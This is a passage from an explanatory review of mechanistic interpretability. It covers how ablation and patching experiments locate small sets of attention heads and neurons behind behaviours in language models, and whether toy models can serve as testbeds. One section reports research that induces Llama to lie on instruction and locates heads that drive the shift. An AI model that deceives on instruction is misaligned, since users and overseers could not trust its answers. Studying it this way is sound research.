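# Small sets of components behind large language model behaviour, and what they imply for toy models

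## What it means for a behaviour to depend on a few components

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Its behaviour comes from training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. The finished network is hard to understand, and mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how its parts produce its output. Researchers in the field often report that one behaviour, such as picking the right name to finish a sentence, depends on a small share of the network's parts. If so, it might be possible to study that behaviour in a much smaller network that is simple enough to understand completely. Whether this follows is largely a matter of what "depends on" means, and researchers have used the phrase for several different experimental results.

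### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the design in a way that is useful for studying its parts. The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum of vectors that every layer reads from and adds to.

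Each layer makes two kinds of addition. Its attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one: a head assigns a weight to each position so far, takes the weighted sum of what the stream holds there, and adds a transformed version of that sum at the current position. The layer's other half, the MLP or feed-forward layer, works on each position separately. Its hidden units are the neurons. A neuron's activation is a single number, and it scales a fixed vector that the layer adds to the stream. One layer therefore does this:

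new stream = old stream + sum of the heads' outputs + sum over neurons of (activation × fixed vector)

After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Since everything enters the stream by addition, the logits split into one direct contribution from each head and each neuron, ignoring a rescaling step. A component also affects the logits indirectly, because later layers take what it added as input.

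A component is any part of a network that an experimenter can alter separately, such as an attention head, a neuron, a single weight or a learned feature. Much of the work on heads uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights and 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

"Feature" has no agreed definition, as Ferrando and colleagues point out. Researchers usually use it to mean a direction in the model's activations that represents some property of the input or output, such as a noun being plural. Features need not correspond to individual neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, whose extent researchers still dispute, networks represent more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. For this reason, some researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, and treat those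 features as the components.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and their connections, proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour. Definitions differ on whether it must be the smallest such subset. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) includes this requirement in its definition. In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Heimersheim and Nanda write that they typically don't claim a circuit is minimal, and test only that its components are enough to produce the behaviour. The size of a published circuit is therefore often an upper bound on the number of components the behaviour needs.

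### Switching components off

To learn what a component contributes, researchers interfere with it and watch the output. The bluntest method is ablation, which means switching the component off. There are three common ways to do this, and they give different results on a task from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). In this task, GPT-2 small completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The paper traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads.

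Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues objected that zero is an arbitrary value, because later components may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant, which zeroing also removes. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of texts. Their reference sentences had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so averaging over them removes the head's information about which name it is but keeps the information that a name should come next. Resample ablation replaces the output with its value on one other input, such as the same sentence with different names.

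The choice between resampling and zeroing a component partly decides which components count as part of the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so the right answer was available. The program computes what proportion of the tokens so far are the letter x. It uses one connection only for the tokens' positions. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling that connection changes nothing and the connection is left out of the circuit. Zeroing it removes the positions and makes the program fail, so the connection is included. The two methods therefore give different circuits, each correct for a slightly different task.

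Zero ablation is still useful. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, found that the feasible versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The study therefore used zero ablation, and it treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs those heads when the alternative is removing them completely.

A more basic problem is that ablation code may not remove the component it is meant to remove. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program that was meant to zero one head of GPT-2 small at a time. The program instead zeroed a slice of the attention block's output after the block had mixed all twelve heads together, so it removed part of each head's contribution. Huang compared it with a corrected version on a copying task. The two versions'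 scores for the 144 heads were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

In activation patching, the more general technique, the experimenter runs the model on one input, saves a component's activation, and inserts it while the model runs on another input. Resample ablation is the case where the inserted activation comes from an input that lacks the information the task needs. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching to zeroing because the choice of inputs controls which information changes. For example, when the model is completing "The Colosseum is in", patching in activations from a sentence about the Louvre identifies the components that handle the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence identifies those that handle the language, and may not affect recall of the fact.

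### Scoring what remains

All these experiments need a measure of how well the damaged model still does the task. The most common measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Because softmax is exponential, this difference is the logarithm of the odds between the two answers. A difference of 0 means even odds, and GPT-2 small's average of 3.56 on these sentences means odds of about 35 to 1.

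Anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out of the logit difference, so a component that only signals that a name comes next doesn't change it. The measure also registers partial damage, which accuracy can miss because a model whose odds on the right name fall from 35:1 to 2:1 still gives the right answer every time. But Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if a model starts out favouring the wrong answer, damage that only flattens its predictions will raise the logit difference and look like an improvement.

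Two ratios turn these scores into statements about a set of components. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write them in a form that makes different tasks comparable. Let m be the average logit difference, M the whole model, C the proposed circuit, M∖C the model with the circuit ablated, and ∅ the model with every component under study ablated. Then

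faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(C) is the score when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Faithfulness is thus how much of the performance survives on the circuit alone, and 1 is ideal. Completeness is how much survives without the circuit, and 0 is ideal. (The name is awkward, since a low score means a more complete circuit.)

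Older papers use the same words somewhat differently. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the gap between the circuit's score and the model's, so smaller was better. Their completeness test was also stricter. It requires the circuit and the full model to have similar scores after any subset of the circuit is removed from both. When that subset is the whole circuit, the test compares m(∅) with m(M∖C), and the difference between them is the numerator of the second ratio. That ratio therefore covers only one case of the original test, and a circuit can pass it but fail on a smaller subset. Wang and colleagues also added a third criterion, minimality, which requires every component in the circuit to make a difference in at least one setting. Researchers still use all three criteria, and *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports them for a recent circuit.

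Neither ratio has to lie between 0 and 1. Some heads reduce the model's preference for the right answer, so a circuit that omits them can outscore the intact model. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, a set of 189 heads did better alone than the intact model. Miller and colleagues also found much higher percentages when they computed the ratio for each prompt and then averaged than when they averaged first and then divided. Single prompts reached tens of thousands of percent, as one would expect when the intact model's logit difference is close to zero. A faithfulness of 0.87 is thus an average over one set of prompts, under one kind of ablation, and the circuit may still match the model poorly on many individual prompts.

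### Necessary, sufficient, specialised

A set of components is necessary for a behaviour if removing it breaks the behaviour. It is sufficient if it can produce the behaviour when the rest of the model is switched off. It is specialised if the model needs it for this behaviour but not for unrelated ones. People often infer one of these claims from another, but evidence for one does not establish the others.

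Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain the difference between necessity and sufficiency. If an answer requires both head A and head B, removing either one breaks the behaviour, so both look necessary. But when the model fails on an input, restoring the right activation in A alone does not fix the answer, because B is still wrong. If either head is enough by itself, removing A changes nothing because B still produces the answer, and an experimenter who ablates heads one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Real models have parallel routes of this kind, including some heads that perform a function only once the usual heads are removed.

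Redundancy is also why researchers need to score a circuit on both faithfulness and completeness. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits running in parallel, either of which can give the answer. One of these circuits alone would have perfect faithfulness but the worst possible completeness, because removing it would leave the other, which does the task just as well.

Researchers use "sufficient" to describe the results of two experiments, one stronger than the other. In the weaker one, they restore a component's correct activation in an otherwise failing run and see the behaviour return. Heimersheim and Nanda give a hypothetical example in which an early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's activation brings the answer back. But that activation comes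 from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel", and the neuron could not have produced the answer without the head. The stronger experiment keeps only the proposed set of components and ablates everything else, and faithfulness measures sufficiency in this stronger sense.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) question whether ablation establishes necessity. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, they argue that an intervention shows an average effect over the prompts tested. Calling a component necessary in a particular case is a claim about what would have happened on that same input without the component, and they hold that this takes further assumptions about what stays fixed. They are surely right that the claims differ. Most of the literature uses "necessary" in the average sense, which is enough for comparing sets of components, provided readers don't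 take it as a claim about each prompt. Joshi and colleagues also warn against calling a circuit "the circuit", since a different set of components might do equally well. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the method supports, which they attribute more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

### An invented example

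In an invented example, a model has 144 heads, and its score on a task is an average logit difference. A researcher picks out ten of the heads (6.9%) and ablates different groups of heads.

| Heads left working | Score | Odds for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| All 144 | 4.0 | 55 to 1 |
| None | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| Only the ten | 3.4 | 30 to 1 |
| All except the ten | 1.0 | 2.7 to 1 |
| All except ten random heads | 3.9 | 49 to 1 |

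Faithfulness is 3.4 / 4.0 = 0.85, so the ten heads are nearly sufficient. Completeness is 1.0 / 4.0 = 0.25, so the ten are necessary for most of the performance, but the other 134 heads can achieve a quarter of it without them. If every head contributed a fixed amount, the two ratios would add up to 1. They add up to 1.10 because the ten alone give 3.4 and the rest alone give 1.0, but together they reach only 4.0, so their contributions partly overlap.

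The random heads in the last row are a control. Removing any ten heads might do harm, so a reader needs this comparison to tell whether a loss of 3.0 is remarkable. Removing ten random heads gives a loss of 0.1. In practice one random draw would not be enough, and it matters where the heads are drawn from. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, compare a circuit with 100 random ones. They distinguish random circuits drawn from the whole model, which may include parts of the real circuit, from those drawn only from outside it.

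The table doesn't show whether the ten heads are specialised. To test that, the researcher needs a second, unrelated task as a control. Suppose the intact model scores 5.0 on choosing between "is" and "are", and 4.9 with ten random heads removed. If it also scores 4.9 with the chosen ten removed, they are specialised as far as this comparison goes. If it scores 1.5, both tasks depend on them, and they may be doing something general, such as passing along the previous word. A single control task can refute specialisation, but making a good case for it takes many.

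Huang's experiment on GPT-2 small is close to a real example of this. The task was to copy the last word of a repeated sequence. Using the corrected ablation, Huang chose the five of 144 heads (3.5%) whose individual removal did the most damage on half of the examples, then measured them on the other half. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.051 for other heads in the same layers and 0.029 for random heads. None of 1,000 random draws of five heads matched the chosen five.

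The evidence for specialisation was much weaker. The same five heads did only 0.139 more damage to copying than to arithmetic, so about two thirds of the damage also appeared on arithmetic. Random sets of heads produced a gap that large often enough (p = 0.078) to leave the question open, and the gap shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274) in a larger rerun. The same test did favour specialisation on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative with 72 heads. Arithmetic is an imperfect control because GPT-2 small got none of the sums right, and it is unclear what it means to damage an ability the model lacks. Even so, five heads can affect a task far more than chance would predict without being specialised for it.

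### The argument for studying toy models

A toy model is a small network trained on a simple or synthetic task so that researchers can work out its full mechanism. Some people use the term more broadly. Ziming Liu, in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026), applies it whenever either the data or the network is simple, including to full-sized language models trained on carefully designed puzzles. The argument below uses the narrower sense, since its appeal is that someone could understand the whole network.

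Premise 1: A few components produce the behaviour in the large model.

Premise 2: Those components work largely independently of the rest of the model.

Premise 3: A small network trained on a suitable task learns the same mechanism.

Conclusion: The small network is a valid testbed for that behaviour.

Premise 1 is close to what Shi and colleagues call the circuit hypothesis, that language models carry out their abilities through small subnetworks. "Few" needs both a share and a count. Ten heads out of 144 is 6.9%. A hundred heads out of 5,000 would be only 2%, but the mechanism would have ten times as many parts. The share measures how concentrated the behaviour is. The count matters more for building a toy model because it shows how much a small network would have to hold. The share also depends on the unit being counted. The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found are 18% of the heads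 in GPT-2 small, but 1.1% of its pairs of a head and a position in the text, because each head is included only at certain positions.

Independence, in premise 2, means that the components need little from the rest of the model and that the rest does not also do the same job. High faithfulness supports the first condition, but under mean ablation the other components still supply their average outputs, so a circuit can score well while depending on those constants. Low completeness supports the second condition. Shi and colleagues propose a stricter test of it, in which the circuit is removed and the remaining network's scores should then be statistically independent of the intact model's scores across inputs. Independence does not imply specialisation, since a set of heads could work without help from the rest and still be used for a dozen tasks. In that case training will have shaped those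 heads to suit all twelve, whereas a small network trained on one task would only have to suit that task.

The first two premises concern only the large model. They make it plausible that the mechanism could fit in a small network, and premise 3 adds that training puts it there. Identical outputs are not enough to show that two models share a mechanism, since different circuits can produce them. The essay *the pea the mouse and the llm* responds to the worry that some mechanisms appear only at scale. It argues that researchers can use small systems to learn what a full explanation looks like before asking which principles survive in larger ones. That aim is more modest than the conclusion above. A valid testbed has to support predictions. If a change in training removes the behaviour from the small network by disabling a certain mechanism, the same change should remove it from the large model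 for the same reason.

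## Experiments that switch off heads and neurons

The argument for toy models begins with the premise that a few components produce a given behaviour in a large model. Most of the evidence for this premise comes from ablation and patching experiments on fully trained models.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known example is the circuit behind GPT-2 small's completion of "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", which Wang and colleagues traced in 2022. Mary is the indirect object here, so they called the task indirect object identification. GPT-2 small does it well. Over 100,000 generated sentences, it ranked the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time. (It gave the right name a probability of only 49% on average, since words other than names can also come next.)

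Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small's heads solve the task by doing something like listing the names, crossing out any name that appears twice, and giving the one that is left. They found these heads with path patching, a version of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. They looked first for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on back to the early layers.

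On the example sentence, the circuit runs as follows:

1. At the second "John", seven heads detect that the name is a repeat. Some of them, the Duplicate Token Heads, attend straight back to the first "John". The others, the Induction Heads, take a longer route. Two Previous Token Heads have already copied information about "John" onto the next word, "went", and the Induction Heads find it there. Both kinds add the position of the first "John" to the residual stream.
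2. At the final word, "to", four S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy that position across. This makes the next group of heads attend less to "John".
3. Three Name Mover Heads, also at "to", attend to the names in the sentence and copy whatever they attend to into the output. With "John" suppressed, they attend mainly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

Two Negative Name Mover Heads oppose the rest by lowering the logit of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads limit the model's loss when it makes a confident mistake. The remaining eight heads are backups that don't normally supply the name.

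The researchers tested several of these roles separately. To check that the Name Mover Heads copy names, they calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. To find out what the heads in step 1 pass on, they replaced those heads' outputs with outputs from other sentences. Using sentences with a different position signal did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-Inhibition Heads. Using sentences with a different repeated name in the same position did less than 8% as much. The heads in step 1 therefore pass on the repeated name's position and very little about which name it is.

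If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence in the middle, such as "Mary had a good day". The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, it did so 0.4% of the time.

When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every other head, the 26 heads (18% of 144) kept 87% of the intact model's logit difference. They left all twelve MLP layers in place for this experiment, and when they ablated all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. A toy model would therefore need something that does what the MLPs do.

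The number 26 also depends on how strict the test is. A set of 13 heads (9%), without the backups or the negative heads, had similar faithfulness but did worse on completeness. Even the full circuit failed the hardest version of the completeness test, which searched for bad cases. The search found groups of heads whose removal left the model's and the circuit's logit differences up to 3.09 apart, which is most of the original logit difference of 3.56.

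### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed all three Name Mover Heads at once to check whether they had missed any similar heads. The logit difference fell by only 5%, which was surprising because path patching had shown that the Name Mover Heads had large direct effects on the output. The two results are compatible because path patching holds the other heads' outputs fixed, while ablation lets them change. Without the Name Mover Heads, other heads copied "Mary" to the output instead.

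Researchers call it self-repair when later components compensate for an ablated one. It can happen with whole layers as well as heads. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) cites work by McGrath and colleagues, who found that later layers compensated for an ablated layer and named this the Hydra effect.

Self-repair makes single ablations understate a component's importance. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference, and ablating it causes later heads, which normally contribute nothing, to add 1.5. The measured drop is then only 0.5. Ablating only these backup heads has no effect, but ablating them together with the original head lowers the logit difference by the full 2.0, four times the sum of the separate drops. A list of important components based on single ablations will therefore tend to omit those with good backups, and the behaviour will seem to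 depend on fewer components than it does.

### Recent studies of attention heads

Researchers have since looked for small sets of heads in much larger models. Yang, Chan and colleagues (*Representations in Motion*, 2026) studied lying in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 1,024 heads. They told the model to be honest or to lie and asked it to judge statements true or false. They then replaced heads' activations in the honest run with the same heads' average activations from the lying run, using 20 instructions to lie and up to 100 statements for each.

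Most heads had little or no effect when patched alone, but a handful in the middle layers had a large one. Patching the top-ranked heads together, up to 30 of them (2.9% of all heads), showed that a few were enough to recover most of the shift towards lying. Patching the same number of random heads did almost nothing. This is sufficiency in the weaker sense, because the rest of the model was still running and the patched activations came from a run that had already processed the instruction. Patching in this direction doesn't show whether a lying model would become honest without those heads.

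It is also unclear whether the heads are specialised for lying. When the model lied, the direction that separates true from false statements in its activations rotated, layer by layer, until it was nearly opposite to the direction in the honest run. Yang and colleagues saw the same kind of rotation in a task with no deception, where the model had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's viewpoint. If the same heads are at work in both tasks, they probably do something more general, like reversing an answer. When the model hallucinated, giving a false answer without being instructed to, true and false statements were less clearly separated, and no single direction described the difference well. The patching experiment covered only lying, so it doesn't show whether a few heads or neurons cause hallucination. A model's refusal of harmful requests can also depend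 on very few components.

A few heads can control a behaviour without carrying it out, which is probably what Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) found in *COMPASS*. They told models to answer maths problems directly, without explanation. For each head, they took the difference between its average activations on problems the model got right and problems it got wrong. They then added a multiple of that difference to a few selected heads while the model answered new problems. This is steering, which tests what heads can do when their activations are changed, not what the model needs them for.

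Steering eight of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads (0.8%) raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 65.0% to 83.7%. Steering just one head gave more than half of that gain, raising accuracy to 75.1%. The random-head control used MATH-500, a harder set, where steering the chosen eight raised accuracy from 40.8% to 45.0%, while steering eight random heads from the same layer raised it to only 41.1%. Most heads contain information about correctness, so finding that information in a head didn't help decide whether to steer it. An older method, which steers the heads where correctness is easiest to read, cut accuracy on MATH-500 to 23.6%.

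The eight heads appear to switch the model between answering at once and working the problem out. The working out can use the whole model, so it would be a mistake to conclude that these heads do the arithmetic. In Llama they are all in the last layer, after which the model does very little before choosing a token, so they can affect later reasoning only through the words the model writes. Steered answers tended to open with "To", as in "To find the total milk collected", followed by the working. A toy model of the switch might be feasible, but it would leave out the reasoning.

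*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for specialisation because it compared the target behaviour with others. The researchers looked for heads in Mistral-7B whose outputs they could largely rebuild from the vectors the model uses to score country names. They reversed the sign of those heads' outputs while the model answered trivia questions. Reversing eight of 1,024 heads (0.8%) noticeably hurt performance on questions whose answer was a country. Performance on other questions declined more gradually as more heads were reversed. Ten random sets of heads, matched for number and layer, had no significant effect when reversed.

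A simpler selection method picked heads whose reversal hurt performance on both kinds of question equally. Those heads matter for trivia in general, but without the comparison they would have looked as specialised as the others. Reversing a head's output changes the residual stream by twice as much as zeroing it, and feeds later layers the opposite of the usual information. This is a harsher test than ablation, so the whole experiment may exaggerate how much the model needs the heads being tested.

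Basile and colleagues also reversed heads associated with toxic words. On one benchmark, reversing eight heads cut the number of toxic replies to 83% of the original, and reversing 32 (3.1% of all heads) cut it to 49%. Reversing 32 random heads cut it only to 95%. The effect was still growing at 32 heads, so reversing eight produced much less than the full effect.

Heads that retrieve a detail from the prompt are the clearest case of components that are sufficient for a behaviour but not necessary for it. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) gave five models a record containing a website's domain name and its IP address (the number that identifies a computer on the internet), and asked for one of the two. They switched off heads one at a time and kept those whose removal hurt this task more than it hurt control tasks such as arithmetic. They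 then excluded heads that merely respond to networking vocabulary, which left between one and nine heads in each model.

They then tested each set as a whole, using a second prompt that had the same record but asked about something else. To measure necessity, they replaced the heads' outputs at the last position with those from the second prompt and recorded how far the log-probability of the right answer fell. To measure sufficiency, they inserted the heads' original outputs into the model's run on the second prompt and recorded how far the log-probability of the domain name or address rose.

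| Model | Heads kept | Fall when replaced | Rise when inserted | Rise with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9 of 128 (7.0%) | 0.103 | 9.35 | −1.03 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 of 128 (3.1%) | 0.020 | 2.04 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5 of 280 (1.8%) | 0.000 | 3.33 | −0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 2 of 224 (0.9%) | 0.000 | 0.18 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 1,152 (0.1%) | 0.000 | 1.22 | 0.06 |

These are natural logarithms, so a rise of 1.22 multiplies the probability by about 3.4, and a rise of 9.35 multiplies it by more than 11,000. In every model, the chosen heads made the answer more likely on a prompt that didn't call for it, and they did so more than random heads did. But replacing them lowered the answer's probability very little, even in Qwen3.5-4B, where the fall of 0.103 means a drop of about a tenth.

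Kadir and colleagues attribute the zeros to the models' near-certainty about the answer. This explanation is partly right. Qwen3-8B gives the right answer odds of about 10,000 to 1, and those odds could drop to 2,000 to 1 with the fall still rounding to zero, so the measure can hide some damage. But at 2,000 to 1 the model would still strongly favour the right answer, so it evidently has other ways to get it. In a separate test, a search that ablated heads in growing groups found sets that did as much damage as the original list of 20 candidates but shared only three to five heads with it.

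Kadir and colleagues also trained detectors to recognise network information from the heads' activations. These were at least 99.5% accurate on the original kind of data. On everyday text, however, the detectors in four of the five models also fired when the question asked for a flight's gate number. The heads may help to copy any short detail from the prompt. This would fit earlier work that the study cites, by Wu and colleagues, who found that long-context models use a small set of "retrieval heads" for copying in general. They too compared removing these heads with removing random ones.

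Detectors that read single neurons were less reliable than those that read whole heads. Kadir and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single number in a head's output, not a unit of the MLP layer. In three models, a detector that read one neuron separated the original examples as well as one that read all the chosen heads. On records from an independent source, the single-neuron detectors did worse than chance in three of the five models, while the whole-head detectors still did well.

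### Choosing components together

Many of these studies rank heads by their individual effects and select the highest-ranked ones. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, tested whether this finds the best set, using gender bias as their main example. They took prompts such as "The technician told the customer that she", changed the pronoun to "he", and patched the attention of selected heads from the changed prompt into the original. The score is the relative change in the ratio between the probabilities of a stereotyped continuation and one that goes against the stereotype, so a score of 0.2 means that the ratio rose by 20%.

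They compared individual ranking with two ways of choosing heads jointly. A greedy search adds whichever head helps most given those already chosen, which is slow because it tries every remaining head at each step. Their own method assigns each head a value from 0 (left alone) to 1 (fully patched) and adjusts all the values at once by gradient descent. A penalty pushes each value towards 0 or 1 and keeps the number of patched heads small.

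The methods chose different heads. On GPT-2 small, only 44% of the heads chosen by either individual ranking or the dial method were chosen by both. The greedy search and the dial method agreed more, at 64%. The methods' scores usually differed modestly, except on Llama-3.2-1B. With a tenth of that model's heads, individual ranking did better than the dial method, 0.450 to 0.366. Adding more heads from the ranking lowered its score to 0.366 at 40% of the heads, where the dial method scored 2.449. Evidently, heads that look useful separately can interfere with each other, and heads that look useless can matter a great deal in combination.

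The study also includes a behaviour that depends on many heads. On one set of gender-bias prompts, patching 120 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads (10%) gave a score of 0.159. Patching 240 (20%) gave 0.190, about 90% of the 0.212 from patching 480 (40%). The best of 1,000 random sets of 240 heads scored only 0.078, so the choice of heads mattered. The effect was more concentrated on a second set of prompts, where patching 120 heads produced 95% of the effect of patching 480.

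On the first set of prompts, the proportions were nearly identical in GPT-2 small, where about 29 heads (20%) also had 90% of the effect of twice as many heads. The same share is about eight times as many heads in GPT-2 XL, and the number of heads matters more for a toy model than the share.

### Facts

In 2022 Dai and colleagues reported "knowledge neurons", individual neurons with a causal link to specific facts. This influential early result encouraged the view that factual recall might be the easiest behaviour to locate, since a model could store a fact such as "the capital of France is Paris" in one place. In the same year Meng and colleagues traced factual predictions to MLP layers in the middle of the network, and changed the model's output by editing the weights there.

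Later work weakened the connection between the two steps. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that locating a fact by causal tracing does not show where to edit it. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a comparison of memory in brains and language models, explains that a component with a strong causal effect may be an important step in a distributed process rather than the place that stores the fact. Editing guided by tracing can still work well, and Yan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which it rivalled fine-tuning, but a successful edit is only weak evidence of where the fact was stored.

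Redundancy also complicates these experiments. Kadir and colleagues describe several studies of "degenerate" knowledge neurons, groups of neurons that carry the same fact, so the model can still recall it after losing any one of them.

Some recent demonstrations still make facts look concentrated in very few neurons. The interpretability company Goodfire asked Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar. When Goodfire removed 18 of the model's roughly 1.6 million neurons (0.001%), the model answered "Simba" and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91. Yavuz ran similar experiments on four small models to examine what such a result establishes.

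Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B to choose a country's capital from two options, and picked out 12 of its roughly 86,000 neurons (0.014%). Zeroing them cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. The result carried over to new questions. The model depended on the 12 neurons for a constant signal, and there was no sign that they carried information about any particular country. Their activations were almost the same on every question, and replacing them with activations from other capital questions had no effect. Swapping activations in this way can distinguish a constant signal from information about the question, which a comparison with random neurons can't do.

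The second experiment used two-step questions. For instance, to name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model has to get from the tower to France and then from France to Paris. Yavuz patched 12 neurons, replacing their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. The three models in this experiment each have between about 130,000 and 180,000 MLP neurons, so 12 is less than 0.01% of them. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer ("France") to the right one. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

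Since 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test all of them. The smallest subset that changed the preference had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it, so no single neuron was essential. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases with a small initial preference for the right answer, compared with 4 of the 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data, so this pattern is tentative.

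In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published in November 2026 as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. This can be reconciled with Yavuz's apparently opposite result. Yavuz's models were small, and their typical mistake was already to give the intermediate answer. The patch also supplied that answer, and pushing a model towards a wrong answer it already tends to give should be easier than removing every route to the right one. Shone and Dunlap's result is more relevant to how many components a fact depends on.

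Shone and Dunlap also found that the neurons involved are usually readable, meaning they represent concepts related to the fact. Earlier researchers had often judged neurons by what activates them, and found that many respond to unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what each neuron adds to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be intelligible.

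A neuron's contribution can be easy to understand even if the neuron isn't specialised. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" for questions about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention the name. The two facts have only the name in common, but removing the neuron could weaken the model's recall of either.

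## Components that every task needs

Some components are even less specialised than the "John" neuron and matter for nearly everything a model does. A model can have very few of them, and an experimenter who ablates them while testing only one task will easily mistake them for that task's mechanism.

### Keystone neurons

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, searched 19 open models for components that every task needs, which they call keystone neurons. They use "neuron" more broadly than usual, to mean any row or column of a layer's weight matrices, including the matrices inside attention. Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.2 million neurons by this definition.

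To find the set, the researchers first gave the model four prompts: a general-knowledge question, a maths problem, a small programming task and a school word problem in Chinese. They averaged the size of each neuron's activation over the model's response, and kept the neurons that ranked near the top of their own matrix on all four prompts. They then zeroed more and more of the highest-ranked neurons until the model's performance collapsed. Because the search continued until the model broke, the interesting result is how small the set can be.

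| Model | Keystone neurons | Perplexity, intact | Keystone neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 57 (0.020%) | 31.9 | 37.0 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 387 (0.24%) | 30.0 | 340 | 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 966 (0.075%) | 11.7 | 115 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90 (0.007%) | 11.8 | 522 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 126 (0.010%) | 15.7 | 19.5 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 11,483 (0.12%) | 14.8 | 207 | 14.5 |

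Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 12 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

With the keystone neurons off, all 19 models scored exactly 0 on benchmarks of general knowledge, maths, programming and multilingual problems. The knowledge benchmark (MMLU) is multiple choice, and random answers would get about a quarter right, so the models had presumably stopped producing readable answers. If so, we can't tell from the scores whether any knowledge survived. Qwen3-8B could still predict text fairly well, since its perplexity rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, so Ji and colleagues' claim that the models lose all their capabilities is too strong for that model.

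The controls are good evidence that the damage depends on which neurons are zeroed. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing 90 random neurons changed little, and it took about 144,000, roughly a tenth of the total, to bring all four scores to 0. Zeroing 90 neurons with unusually large weights cut the maths score from 49.6% to 29.5% but the knowledge score only from 71.3% to 67.6%. Repeating the search with different prompts found mostly the same neurons, with an average overlap between 74% and 97% depending on the model. But none of these controls separates neurons that are active on every task from neurons that are merely very active. Testing that would require ablating neurons that are just as active but only on one kind of prompt.

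### Super weights

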